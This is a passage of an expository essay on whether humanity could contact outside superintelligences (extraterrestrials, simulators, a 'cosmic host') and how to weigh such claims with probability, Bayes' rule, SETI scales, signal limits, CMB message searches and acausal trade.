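# Contact with outside superintelligences: whether it is possible, and how a civilisation should treat claims of it

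## What a claim of contact asserts

Contact with an outside superintelligence would mean that information had passed, in one direction or both, between humanity and a mind that did not arise from human civilisation and far exceeds the best human minds. Prophets and mystics have reported something like this for centuries. Astronomers have looked for other minds since about 1960, in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Philosophers have added another candidate, a being that runs the simulation we would live in if our world were simulated. No report of contact has won general acceptance. It remains open whether such a mind could reach us, and how a civilisation should treat claims of contact while nobody can settle them. Both questions depend on what a claim of contact asserts, and it asserts more than it first appears to.

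### Minds, channels and influence

An outside intelligence is any mind that did not arise from human civilisation, whether an extraterrestrial, a simulator or a being from another universe. Superintelligence is a separate property, which a machine built on Earth could have and extraterrestrials who had only just invented radio would lack. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can do, they perform much worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a conversation in real time.

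SETI researchers mean something much weaker by "intelligence". *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines the word, as used in the field's name, as the ability to engineer technology that astronomers might detect, which humans already have. A successful SETI search would therefore find an outside intelligence, but not necessarily a superintelligence.

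A contact channel is any route, such as radio, by which information passes from an outside intelligence to us, from us to it, or both ways. A channel needs a compatible sender and receiver. *Impact of technological synchronicity on prospects for CETI* (2011) points out that parties cannot detect each other unless they use the same method with matching settings, even if they transmit continuously.

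Contact occurs when information crosses such a channel and the receiver can tell that a mind is behind it. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) uses the word more broadly, for the discovery of any extraterrestrial life, including a fossil microbe. That sense is too broad here because the question is about minds.

An outside intelligence influences us if it makes a difference to our world or our choices, whether or not we ever hear from it. *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, began from the possibility that we already live in some superintelligence's domain. One participant reasoned that such a mind would get what it wanted, so its goals should show up as conditions that almost always hold, and suggested the laws of physics as a possible example. It is hard to think of an observation that could count against this. But if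 it were true, the mind would have shaped every event in human history without any contact.

Contact can be one-way or two-way. *The Number of Possible CETIs within Our Galaxy and the Communication Probability* (2022), a simulation of communicating civilisations across the galaxy, counts contact as one-way when one civilisation receives another's signal and does not respond, and as two-way when the receiver replies and the reply arrives. If a signal reaches Earth from 1,000 light years away, we have one-way contact even if the senders died out long ago. Two-way contact would require them to survive for at least 2,000 years after transmitting, because their signal and our reply would each take 1,000 years to arrive.

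Information could also flow only outwards, from us to an outside intelligence. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, a philosophical paper that argues for taking seriously the idea that aliens are active on Earth, describes concealed probes that gather information about us and send us none. Such observers would have contact with us without our having any with them.

### Five propositions in one claim

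Someone who announces that a superintelligence has sent a message is asserting at least five things:

1. Existence: the mind exists.
2. Channel: a contact channel connects it to us.
3. Origin: this message came through that channel.
4. Capability: the sender is as capable as the claim makes out.
5. Trust: what the sender says is true, and its aims are acceptable.

Proof of origin, that a message came from the claimed sender, would also prove that the sender exists and has a channel to us. Existence and a channel do not entail origin, and none of the three entails capability or trust. Trust requires both honesty and aims that are safe for us, because a sender could tell us only the truth in the service of aims that would ruin us.

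People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for all of them. *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (2025) cites a survey in which 58.2% of astrobiologists considered extraterrestrial intelligence probable. That figure bears only on whether intelligence in the weak SETI sense exists, and it adds almost no support to a claim about any particular message. People make a similar mistake with physical objects. The Loeb Scale grades bodies that enter the solar system from interstellar space, from clearly natural up to confirmed technology, and *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) cautions that its scores do not measure the probability of artificial origin. The paper argues that without a middle category, people either treat a strange object as natural until someone proves otherwise or talk as if its strangeness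 already justified dramatic conclusions.

The cost of running the propositions together shows up in arithmetic. The probability that all five hold is a product:

P(all five) = P(existence) × P(channel, given existence) × P(origin, given both) × P(capability, given those three) × P(trust, given those four)

If each of the five factors is one half, their product is 1/32, or about 3%. So a person who thinks every step is as likely as not, which is generous to most claims of contact, should still think the whole claim is very probably false.

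The "given" clauses matter because the propositions are not independent. The same problem arises with the Rio Scale, which SETI scientists use to tell the public how much a reported signal matters. *Rio 2.0* (Forgan, Wright and colleagues, 2018) computes a signal's credibility by multiplying three probabilities: that the phenomenon is real, that the instrument did not produce it, and that it is neither natural nor human-made. It adds that one fact can affect more than one of the three. Multiplying such probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer.

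A critic can make any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough conditions, which is a fair objection to this kind of calculation. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) lists nine conditions that must hold for a signal to give one nation a dominating technology. For example, the signal must come from one of the nearest stars and be intelligible. It must be strong enough to carry dense information, yet so weak that only the largest telescopes can detect it, and the physics it teaches must be new but not too advanced for anyone here to use. Multiplying nine probabilities of 50% gives 0.2%, while multiplying nine of 90% gives 39%, so the number of conditions settles little until somebody defends a value for each. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* multiplies three factors (advanced civilisations exist, at least one sends out probes, the probes have reached Earth)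 and concludes that the starting probability of aliens here is not extremely low. That conclusion depends on the judgements that many such civilisations probably exist and that most are old enough for their probes to have arrived. A reader who doubts the first judgement has no reason to accept the result.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probabilities like these should move when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

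posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive result. That is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, so the patient is more likely to be sick than before the test but still more likely to be healthy than sick. In a group of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so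 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick.

The effect is larger for rarer conditions. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and an eye feature that appears in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it. The feature is 10 times as common in people with the condition, which makes it fairly good evidence, but the odds that someone with the feature has the condition are still only about 1 to 1,500.

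For a claim of contact, the "if it is false" side of the ratio has to cover every ordinary explanation, meaning any that needs no outside intelligence, such as error, fraud, interference or hallucination. The ratio also depends on which proposition is in question. If astronomers decoded the sentence "we mean you no harm" from a transmission they had traced to another star, it would be overwhelming evidence that an outside intelligence exists, but almost no evidence that the sender can be trusted. A hostile sender has every reason to transmit the same words, so the ratio for trust is close to 1.

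### A radio signal, a voice and a document

Suppose first that a radio telescope picks up a narrowband signal, one whose power sits in a very thin slice of frequencies. Candidates of this kind have so far failed on origin. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) gave blc1 a credibility of 0.00001, largely because the signal looked like human interference and did not repeat. Suppose that other observatories detect this new signal with other equipment, and experts rule out every natural and human source. That would establish existence, channel and origin together, without anyone having to believe in the senders beforehand. A readable message would strengthen the case for origin a little. On the questionnaire that Forgan and colleagues devised, a signal with clearly designed content scores one point more than a bare narrowband carrier from beyond Earth, and one point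 raises confidence by roughly a factor of three.

A detected signal is little evidence that the senders are more capable than we are, since we can build transmitters too. *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (George and Chen, 2021) treats detection as a yes-or-no question that takes much less power to answer than communication does, and notes that a signal meant to attract attention may need only a few bits. A few bits are not enough to demonstrate superior intellect or state the senders' aims. Such a signal is a beacon, which shows only that a transmitter exists (Wright and colleagues allow beacons to carry content and suggest "dial tone" for the empty kind). It contains no claim that could be true or false beyond the sender's presence, so it gives us no reason to trust the senders more or less. The signal might also not be meant for us. Voros distinguishes deliberate signs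 from incidental ones, such as leakage from a civilisation's own broadcasts. Leakage is less likely to be a trick than a message addressed to strangers, but anyone who wanted to learn the senders' intentions from it would first have to understand it.

SETI's procedures treat some of these matters separately. Under the draft rules for discoverers in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), verification means establishing that a signal or other evidence is due to extraterrestrial intelligence, and any information content is a further item in the report. The Rio questionnaire covers the distance of the source, the prospects for communication and the sender's awareness of us, but has no question about how intelligent the sender is or whether it tells the truth.

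A voice heard in a vision is nearly the reverse case. The message has plenty of content in a language the hearer understands, and it may well include assurances of the speaker's power and goodwill, which bear directly on capability and trust. But nothing outside the experience supports existence, channel or origin. The hearer's sincerity can establish that the experience took place but not where the voice came from, because the hearer's own brain might produce an experience that feels exactly the same.

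*The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis* gives witnesses more credit than most academic writing on the subject does, and cites laboratory work in which confident witnesses, questioned under unbiased conditions, were highly accurate on average. Yet it concedes that nobody can identify an unknown object as an alien craft, because nobody knows what an alien craft looks like. Nobody knows what an alien voice sounds like either, so the same problem applies to reports of voices. Forgan and colleagues are harsher, listing reports of alien abduction among known psychological effects. These score zero on the part of their questionnaire about instruments and observers, and under their formula, full marks everywhere else could not then raise the credibility above 1 in 100,000. That limit is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and comes from a form designed for telescope data. A believer could reasonably object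 that the scoring rules out contact through personal experience from the start, though this objection is not evidence that such contact occurs.

The last case is an anonymous document said to come from a simulator. The evidence is not in doubt, since anyone can read the text. If simulators exist, the channel needs little further explanation, because whoever runs the computation could presumably place a document anywhere in it. The claim is weakest on origin. A second observatory can check a radio signal by pointing at the same part of the sky, but a document that turns up in somebody's inbox can't be checked this way. People also write such documents as hoaxes, as fiction or in earnest, so one is not much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a simulator had ever written to us were one to a million, and that the document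 were twice as probable if one had written as if none had. The odds after seeing the document would be two to a million.

Even a genuine document would not settle whether the simulator is superintelligent. A simulator needs an enormous computer and the skill to run it, but it need not outdo the best human brains in practically every field. Trust would be even harder to establish than in the radio case, because a simulator could make every check of its statements come out in its favour, whereas a radio sender many light years away has no control over our laboratories.

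## Whether superintelligences exist elsewhere and could send us a signal

Nobody has observed a mind from outside human civilisation, so the case that superintelligences exist elsewhere rests on argument. One argument is that, given the age of the galaxy, most other civilisations in it, if there are any, consist of machines far more intelligent than we are. Another is that we may be living inside a simulation, given the computing power that future civilisations might have. Even if either argument is right, we may never receive a message, because a superintelligence may be somewhere its signals can't reach us, or may choose not to send any.

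### Old civilisations and machine minds

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick thinks we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence has evolved beyond flesh and blood into artificial intelligence. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, rested this on three premises:

1. Extraterrestrial civilisations could be billions of years old.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
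3. In the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces minds far beyond biological ones.

The first premise comes from astronomy. Sun-like stars began to form within about a billion years of the Big Bang, which happened 13.7 billion years ago on the estimate Dick used. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first intelligent beings appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. But this assumes Earth's pace is typical. If intelligence usually takes 20 billion years and Earth was lucky, there are no ancient civilisations.

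We have one data point for the second premise, our own civilisation, and it shows only that a civilisation with radio can last about a century. According to Dick, an impact serious enough to bring down civilisation might come every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. He doubts that even a nuclear war would send humanity back to the beginning. But he admits that, beyond the one data point, estimates of how long civilisations last depend on whether one is an optimist or a pessimist.

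The third premise rests on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that a society will improve its intelligence as much as it can. Competition is supposed to enforce this, because a society that doesn't improve its intelligence falls behind those that do. He acknowledges that no accepted theory of cultural evolution supports the principle, and he relies on extrapolation from trends on Earth and on forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He concludes that the biological phase of a technological civilisation lasts a few thousand years at most, and that only one civilisation in a million is still in it. That figure comes from dividing a biological phase of a thousand years by a civilisation's lifetime of a billion years. If civilisations typically last 10,000 years instead, it becomes one in ten.

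Schneider (2016), a philosopher writing in Nautilus, reached the same view but gave more attention to hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors in a microprocessor switch billions of times. A machine mind can also be in several places at once, keep backups and survive a journey between stars. She counts a biological brain enhanced to superintelligence as postbiological too, so her claim does not require minds to run on silicon. Judging by the human case, she thinks the transition to postbiological intelligence may take only a few hundred years.

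All of this depends on other civilisations existing. Dick and Schneider give little reason to think that any do, but their account of what old civilisations would be like would still help us interpret a detection. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so almost any transmitter we found would belong to a civilisation older than ours. If Dick and Schneider are right, the sender would probably be a superintelligence, even though a bare signal would contain no evidence of that.

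### The simulation argument

LessWrong's *Simulation argument* gives a short version of an argument Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose that advanced civilisations can and do run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, using a tiny fraction of their computing power. If they ran 1,000 complete simulations of our civilisation, there would be 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. No one could tell from the inside whether they were simulated, so anyone in this position should put the odds of being simulated at 1,000 to 1.

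The general formula is short:

fraction of people who are simulated = pN / (pN + 1)

Here p is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations each of them runs. If N is 1,000, about 91% of people are simulated when p is 1%, but only 1% are when p is one in 100,000. So the argument establishes only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run such simulations, almost none that could run them chooses to, or we are almost certainly in one. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* concludes that there is no significant chance that our descendants will run ancestor simulations unless we are living in one now.

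The formula also assumes that civilisations that die out early have about as many people as those that go on to run simulations. If the ones that die out early have vastly more people, most people could still be unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.

A deeper objection to the simulation argument is that it assumes simulated people would be conscious. If they weren't, anyone who is conscious could infer that they are not simulated. Schneider thinks nobody knows whether silicon can support consciousness. She suggests a test for when surgeons can replace parts of the brain that serve attention and working memory with chips. If patients lost some kind of experience whenever the chip was made of silicon, that would count against conscious machines and so against the simulation argument. Until we have such a result, I see no way to assign the argument's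 premises more than rough probabilities.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) groups these possibilities with several others under the term "cosmic host", meaning whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate at the largest scale of everything that exists. The host might consist of simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks there probably is one, because it could exist in so many ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many extremely advanced civilisations. Some theories of cosmic inflation also predict a vast number of other universes. A superintelligence that humans build later would also count.

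He is much more cautious about the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us. He writes that this part arguably isn't even likely to contain extraterrestrial civilisations. Cosmology therefore most easily supports the existence of members of the host outside the observable universe, and no signal from them can have reached us.

What would we owe such a host? Bostrom supposes that its members may have norms, as nations and clubs do, and gives two kinds of reason to respect them. The prudential reason is that our fate might depend on whether we conform. The moral reason could rest on any of three grounds:

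- The host's norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- We might owe the host ordinary consideration, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that.
- If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, beings who surpass us in nearly every other field of knowledge are more likely than we are to have found them.

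He concludes that humanity should design any superintelligence it builds to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and does not insist on getting its own way. He also suspects that the host would dislike delays that raise the chance that we never build superintelligence. He is much less sure whether the host would prefer us to build it early or late, because nobody knows how timing would affect the superintelligence's character.

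The railway analogy fails in an important respect, because the other passengers have said what they want and the host has told us nothing. Bostrom recognises this and considers the view that, without direct communication, we can learn the host's moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. If so, a duty to follow the host's norms adds little to what we would have concluded anyway, and people could exploit it by claiming to speak for the host. This objection doesn't apply to the manuscript's more modest advice, which is to ask how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer and to avoid using up options that a better-informed generation might want.

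In the LessWrong post *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, Mitchell Porter asked what the possibilities were that we already live in some superintelligence's domain, how probable they were and how they should affect our choices. One participant replied, "Endless, negligible, and not at all." Another objected to the last part, because a computer running our world might have flaws that we could exploit. A third thought the idea deserved a moment's attention because the stakes could be enormous. Such a mind might grant prayers, for example, or reward people for making paperclips. But since no evidence favoured any of these possibilities over the others, this participant would set the idea aside until an improbable event with no apparent cause occurred. I think that is the right policy, because a possible superintelligence that rewards an action gives us no reason to perform it if another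 that punishes the same action is just as likely.

Other replies compared us to animals living among humans. Some humans clear animals' habitat to plant crops, and others campaign for animal rights. One participant guessed that lions might want nothing better than a decent zoo, and another replied that the same might be true of us.

### The Fermi paradox and the zoo hypothesis

If old civilisations are common, their absence from Earth needs explaining. This problem, known as the Fermi paradox, dates from 1950, and the astrophysicist Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 5% of the speed of light would cross it in two million years. A civilisation four billion years old would have had time to do that 2,000 times. Stops to settle planets and build more ships would slow the expansion,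 but it would still take far less than four billion years. Hart and Tipler argued that no other civilisations exist, because none has reached Earth.

This is awkward for Dick, because durable machines that can copy themselves could spread more easily than biological colonists. He takes the paradox seriously but doesn't think it rules out extraterrestrials, since machine minds may have a psychology quite unlike ours and no wish to colonise. That is possible, but under his own Intelligence Principle these minds would always seek more knowledge, which would give them a motive to explore.

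A less drastic explanation for the silence is that we have been listening at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Scientific American's *Want to Talk to Aliens?* reported on more than 150,000 simulations by the astronomer Marcelo Lares and his colleagues. They placed civilisations at random through the galaxy and varied when each began to broadcast, how far its signals reached and how long it kept going. Contact was rare unless broadcasters were numerous or long-lived, and it was most likely when a civilisation first acquired the right technology. Lares and his colleagues concluded that our failure to hear anything means little. This accounts well for the lack of radio signals, but it does not explain why no one has come here, which was Hart and Tipler's point.

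The zoo hypothesis is that advanced civilisations know about us but deliberately leave us alone, which would explain why we have detected nothing. If no such civilisations exist, we should expect to detect nothing with at least as much confidence, so the silence cannot favour the zoo hypothesis over the hypothesis that nobody is there.

The zoo hypothesis also requires every civilisation able to reach us to cooperate. Suppose each has a 1% chance of breaking the silence at some point, independently of the others. With 100 civilisations, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 37%. With 1,000, it is about 0.004%. So the hypothesis works only if such civilisations are few, if one power polices the rest, or if they tend to arrive at the same rule. Bostrom's view that advanced societies might converge on shared values offers some support for the last possibility. A defender could add that leaving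 others alone is an obvious rule for strangers to settle on when they cannot confer. I find this less obvious than it sounds, because humans would disagree about whether a small probe in the asteroid belt counts as interference.

Some versions of the hypothesis do make predictions. Keepers who watch us closely would need instruments, which a search of the solar system might find. Dick expects postbiological minds to be more interested in receiving signals from younger species than in sending any. He suggests that they might study us as anthropologists study our own ancestors, in which case "they may be closer than we think". Keepers who are waiting for us to reach some level of development would break their silence when we reached it. Unless the keepers can screen our whole view of the sky, we should also see no large-scale engineering in any galaxy that we can observe well. A believer can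 protect the hypothesis by adding that the keepers hide their instruments and fake the stars, but then no observation could support it until the keepers chose to reveal themselves.

### Answered prayer as a claim about natural powers

Many people believe that a hidden power already listens to us and responds. In *Answered Prayer Seems Implausible*, the economist Robin Hanson considers this as a claim about beings within the natural universe. He says he can't confidently rule out vast powers somewhere, or even powers near Earth that stay mostly hidden and occasionally nudge human history. He finds it much harder to believe that such powers read unspoken thoughts and then, on average, improve the circumstances of the people who had them.

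His objection is mainly about motive. Monitoring billions of minds and adjusting events around each of them would take far more knowledge and effort than steering humanity's overall course, and these powers do not seem to do even that. They would be withholding help until someone asked sincerely enough, which favours people who are popular or who can pay others to pray for them. If they wanted praise, they could get much more of it by making themselves known. Prayer may well reduce stress and make people more cooperative, but people can get the same benefits from similar faith in human rulers, as Hanson says most did through most of the farming era. A story that fits all of this would need many improbable assumptions, whereas wishful thinking would lead people to pray whether or not anyone was listening.

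Hanson does not mention the limit set by the speed of light. A being 100 light years away could not learn of a prayer until a century after it was made, even if it could read brain activity at that distance. Any natural power that answers prayers within a week must operate inside or just outside the solar system, or be running the world as a simulation.

Testing whether an outside power answers prayers requires comparing similar people, only some of whom have others praying for them. A philosophical paper on the *evidential challenge for petitionary prayer* points out that if someone prays for sunshine and the sun shines the next day, this does not even suggest that God answered, because the sun might have shone anyway. Hanson says that randomised trials find no benefit for people who do not know that others are praying for them, though he admits he has read little of the vast literature.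 Such a result counts against powers that help on average, but not against a power that helps rarely or avoids being studied.

Readers objected that most believers pray to the ground of all existence, not to a powerful creature inside the universe. They are right that his argument does not apply to that belief. One reader also asked how anybody could know what a transcendent intelligence is trying to achieve, but if we can't know that, we also can't predict that it would answer prayers.

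### Radio, lasers and the limits on them

Signals from a distant civilisation are limited in how soon they can arrive and how much information they can carry. No signal can travel faster than light, so sending a question 100 light years and receiving an answer would take at least 200 years, however powerful the transmitters. Even an exchange with a planet orbiting the nearest star, just over four light years away, would take more than eight years. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message to a star cluster roughly 25,000 light years away, so the earliest possible reply would arrive about 50,000 years after the message was sent.

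Signal delay also limits who could have answered us by now. If Earth's radio emissions have been spreading for about 100 years, a reply to them could have reached us only from within 50 light years. Even at that range the emissions would be hard to detect because, as Schneider notes, they are weak and soon blend into the galaxy's natural noise.

The information engineer Claude Shannon worked out how much a noisy channel can carry:

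C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the signal's bandwidth (the range of frequencies it occupies, in hertz), S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise within that range. If the signal is 1 hertz wide and exactly as strong as the noise, then S/N is 1, log₂(2) is 1, and the channel carries at most one bit per second. At that rate, a million bits, enough for about 20,000 words of plain text, would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

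Using a wider band does little to speed up a weak signal, because it also lets in more noise. A signal only as strong as the noise in a single hertz can carry 1 bit per second in that hertz, and no more than about 1.44 however widely the sender spreads the same power. Widening the band helps a strong signal much more. A signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise in a single hertz can carry about 10 bits per second there, and 1,000 bits per second if the sender spreads the same total power over 1,000 hertz. An information-rich signal therefore needs to arrive with a lot of power. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the sender must transmit 100 times as much power to keep the same capacity at ten times the distance.

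Lasers ease this by concentrating the power in a much narrower beam. A beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the transmitter. A radio dish 10 metres wide, working at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, would spread its beam over about two light years after travelling 100. An infrared laser with a mirror of the same size would spread its beam over less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. With so narrow a beam, the sender has to know exactly where we will be when the light arrives. A laser is therefore useful mainly for signalling to a civilisation whose location the sender already knows, rather than for finding out whether one exists.

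### Probes and simulators

A probe in the solar system would remove most of the delay. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and about eight hours to Neptune and back. If the probe were superintelligent, we could talk to it at close to a normal pace, though it still couldn't consult its makers faster than light allows. Dick mentions Bracewell probes, which would wait in a planetary system to make contact with its inhabitants, and self-copying machines that could roam the galaxy.

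With a probe, the wait comes before contact, during the journey. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light takes 10,000 years to cover 100 light years, so any probe here now from that distance must have been launched before humans had writing or radio. Its makers would therefore have sent it because Earth had life, or as part of a general survey. No search has found such a probe. Reports of alien craft are a separate matter because they depend on how reliable the witnesses are.

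A simulator would face neither limit. It could read the state of our world directly, so we would not need a transmitter to reach it. It could also pause the computation for any length of time while composing a reply, and the reply would seem to us to arrive at once. Shannon's formula would not restrict it either, since it would not have to send a signal through interstellar noise.

A simulator might still have reasons not to contact us. Bostrom points out that the purpose of a simulation may require the simulator not to interfere. He compares this to parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm. They could legally give the child a serum that guaranteed it, but they might hold back because the choice should be the child's. Whether a simulator sends a message therefore depends almost entirely on what it wants, and we can learn almost nothing about that from our physics and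 engineering. So although simulators are the candidates most able to contact us, their behaviour is the hardest to predict.

### What a two-way conversation would need

The number of exchanges two civilisations can have is at most the number of years they both last divided by twice the distance between them in light years. In 5,000 years, about the length of recorded human history, a civilisation could complete 25 exchanges with a partner 100 light years away, or two with a partner 1,000 light years away. If checking a sender's claims took 20 rounds of question and answer, it would take 4,000 years at the nearer distance. The astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, whom Dick quotes, observed that two-way radio is unsatisfactory for beings who live for decades but would be much more interesting for very long-lived ones. Machine minds might not object to the pace, but humans would need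 institutions that could preserve a question and maintain interest in it for the two centuries a reply would take at the nearer distance.

Both sides also need enough power, receivers pointed in the right direction when the signal arrives, and a shared code. At a distance of 100 light years, asking what a symbol means and getting a reply takes 200 years, so the first message has to include an explanation of its own language and answers to the questions it will raise. A sensible sender would therefore transmit something more like an encyclopaedia than a greeting. It could also send a program that answers questions on the spot, which would avoid the delay but require us to run software from an unknown sender.

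Someone on Earth would also have to decide to transmit. Schneider calls it reckless to send powerful signals to other stars before we know how to control superintelligent machines, since a single hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. She would wait until we had superintelligent machines of our own to advise us. Supporters reply that older minds are more likely than we are to know how to make themselves understood by a less capable species, so we should let them find us. Schneider accepts this as a reason to transmit but thinks the danger outweighs it.

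### A creator's message in the microwave background

If somebody made the universe on purpose, they could have left a message in it from the start. In their 2005 paper *Message in the Sky*, the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee assumed that the author of such a message would want every advanced civilisation to find it. They proposed looking in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. It fills the whole sky and anyone with advanced technology can measure it, whereas a message in the human genome would reach only one kind of life. Only someone present at the creation could have written a message across the whole sky, because distant regions of it have had no contact with one another since the beginning.

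The cosmic microwave background is almost uniform, with temperature differences of about one part in 100,000. Cosmologists summarise these differences in a list of numbers that record how strongly the temperature varies at each angular scale, from half the sky down to small fractions of a degree. Hsu and Zee proposed that a creator could tune the physics of the early universe so that each number came out above, below or exactly at its expected value. Using these three outcomes as symbols, the creator could write out square tables of numbers, called Cartan matrices, that specify the mathematical symmetries behind the forces of nature. Any civilisation with good physics could check the message. Hsu and Zee put the upper limit on its length at about 100,000 bits.

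The cosmologists Scott and Zibin replied in *The Real Message in the Sky* that most of this capacity does not exist. Observers in different places receive the radiation from different parts of the early universe, so they measure somewhat different numbers. Neighbouring numbers in the list also depend on one another, because the physics smooths out fine detail. Scott and Zibin conservatively estimated that about 300 bits could be the same for everyone. They added that the first few hundred numbers had already been measured well and held no message that stood out from the noise. In a later note, Hsu and Zee called the assumption about smoothing arbitrary and said that 300 bits would be enough for a short version of the message. The largest table they print has 36 entries, each one of three symbols, and needs about 57 bits, so 300 bits would hold a few tables of that size.

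In *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum*, Hippke (2020) looked for a message in measurements from the Planck and WMAP satellites. He wrote 1 where the measurement was higher than the standard cosmological model predicts and 0 where it was lower. He saw no sign in the data of the separate levels that three symbols would produce, so he used two. He estimated that the message could hold about 1,000 bits, give or take a factor of a few, and published the first 500.

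The two satellites agreed on 409 of those 500 digits. Hippke compared the sequence with the binary digits of π, e, the golden ratio and the square root of 2, then did the same with the 1s and 0s swapped. He also looked up pieces of it in an online encyclopaedia of integer sequences. He repeated the tests on a version stretched to match what observers in the far future would see. He also checked the sequence for repetition and ran a standard set of tests for randomness. The sequence had 254 of one digit and 246 of the other, about what 500 tosses of a fair coin would give. He found no meaningful message.

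How much this rules out depends on the errors in the data. Hippke estimated that a digit on which both satellites agree is right about 90% of the time, and any other digit about 60% of the time. On those figures, roughly 85% of the 500 digits are correct. If the sequence had been π written out from the beginning, about 420 digits would have matched, compared with about 250 by chance, so the comparison with famous constants was a good test. The encyclopaedia search was a poor test because a single wrong digit can spoil an exact match, and if errors are independent, a stretch of 20 digits has only about a 4% chance of containing none. The randomness tests would miss a message that looks random, as the digits of π do.

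The search makes a short, plain message in this code unlikely, but it has almost no bearing on whether there was a creator. Hippke acknowledges that his paper may contain the correct message and that we may not understand it. If someone did decode it, we would have one-way contact with an author who might no longer exist. Hsu and Zee suggest, half seriously, that the creator could be a high-school student in a larger universe who started ours as a science experiment and has since forgotten about it.

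## Influence without any signal

The routes described so far all need something to reach us, such as a radio wave, a probe or data that a simulator writes into our world. Some philosophers and AI researchers think an outside intelligence could affect our choices even if nothing reached us. In this acausal influence, somebody chooses differently because of their reasoning about another agent. The speed of light would not limit this, so the other agent could be in a distant galaxy or a different universe.

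### A prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

Two players sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and scores points that depend on both choices:

| Your choice | Your score if the other cooperates | Your score if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1 point when you could have had 3.

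Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of you, with the same memories and habits of thought, and let p be the probability that the two of you choose alike. You can expect 3p points if you cooperate and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if you defect. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, you can expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

Causal decision theory rejects this calculation because it rates an action only by its effects, and your choice has no effect in the other room. If the other player cooperates with probability q, then q is the same whatever you do. Cooperating earns you 3q and defecting earns you 1 + 4q, which is always more. Evidential decision theory accepts the calculation because it treats your choice as evidence about your copy's. Logical decision theories also recommend cooperating, on the grounds that the same reasoning is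 running in both rooms and you are in effect choosing its result in both. Causal theorists admit that pairs of cooperating copies end up richer, but they answer that each copy would have been richer still by defecting. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

### What acausal trade adds

Acausal trade extends the idea from near-copies, which only need to think alike, to agents with different aims. Fox, in *Gems from the wiki acausal trade*, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps with no direct evidence that the other exists. According to *Acausal trade*, neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. This is why a forum post also called *Acausal Trade* distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom you will meet afterwards, from a copy in the next universe.

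Suppose a machine in another universe wants paperclips, and we want it to spare a civilisation there. Making the paperclips uses resources worth 1 unit to us, and the civilisation's survival is worth 5 units to us. If making them raises by r the probability that the machine spares the civilisation, our expected gain is 5r − 1, so the deal is worth making only if r is above 20%. Our estimate of r has to account for the chances that the machine exists, that we have guessed its wishes correctly, that it has predicted us correctly, and that it acts on that prediction.

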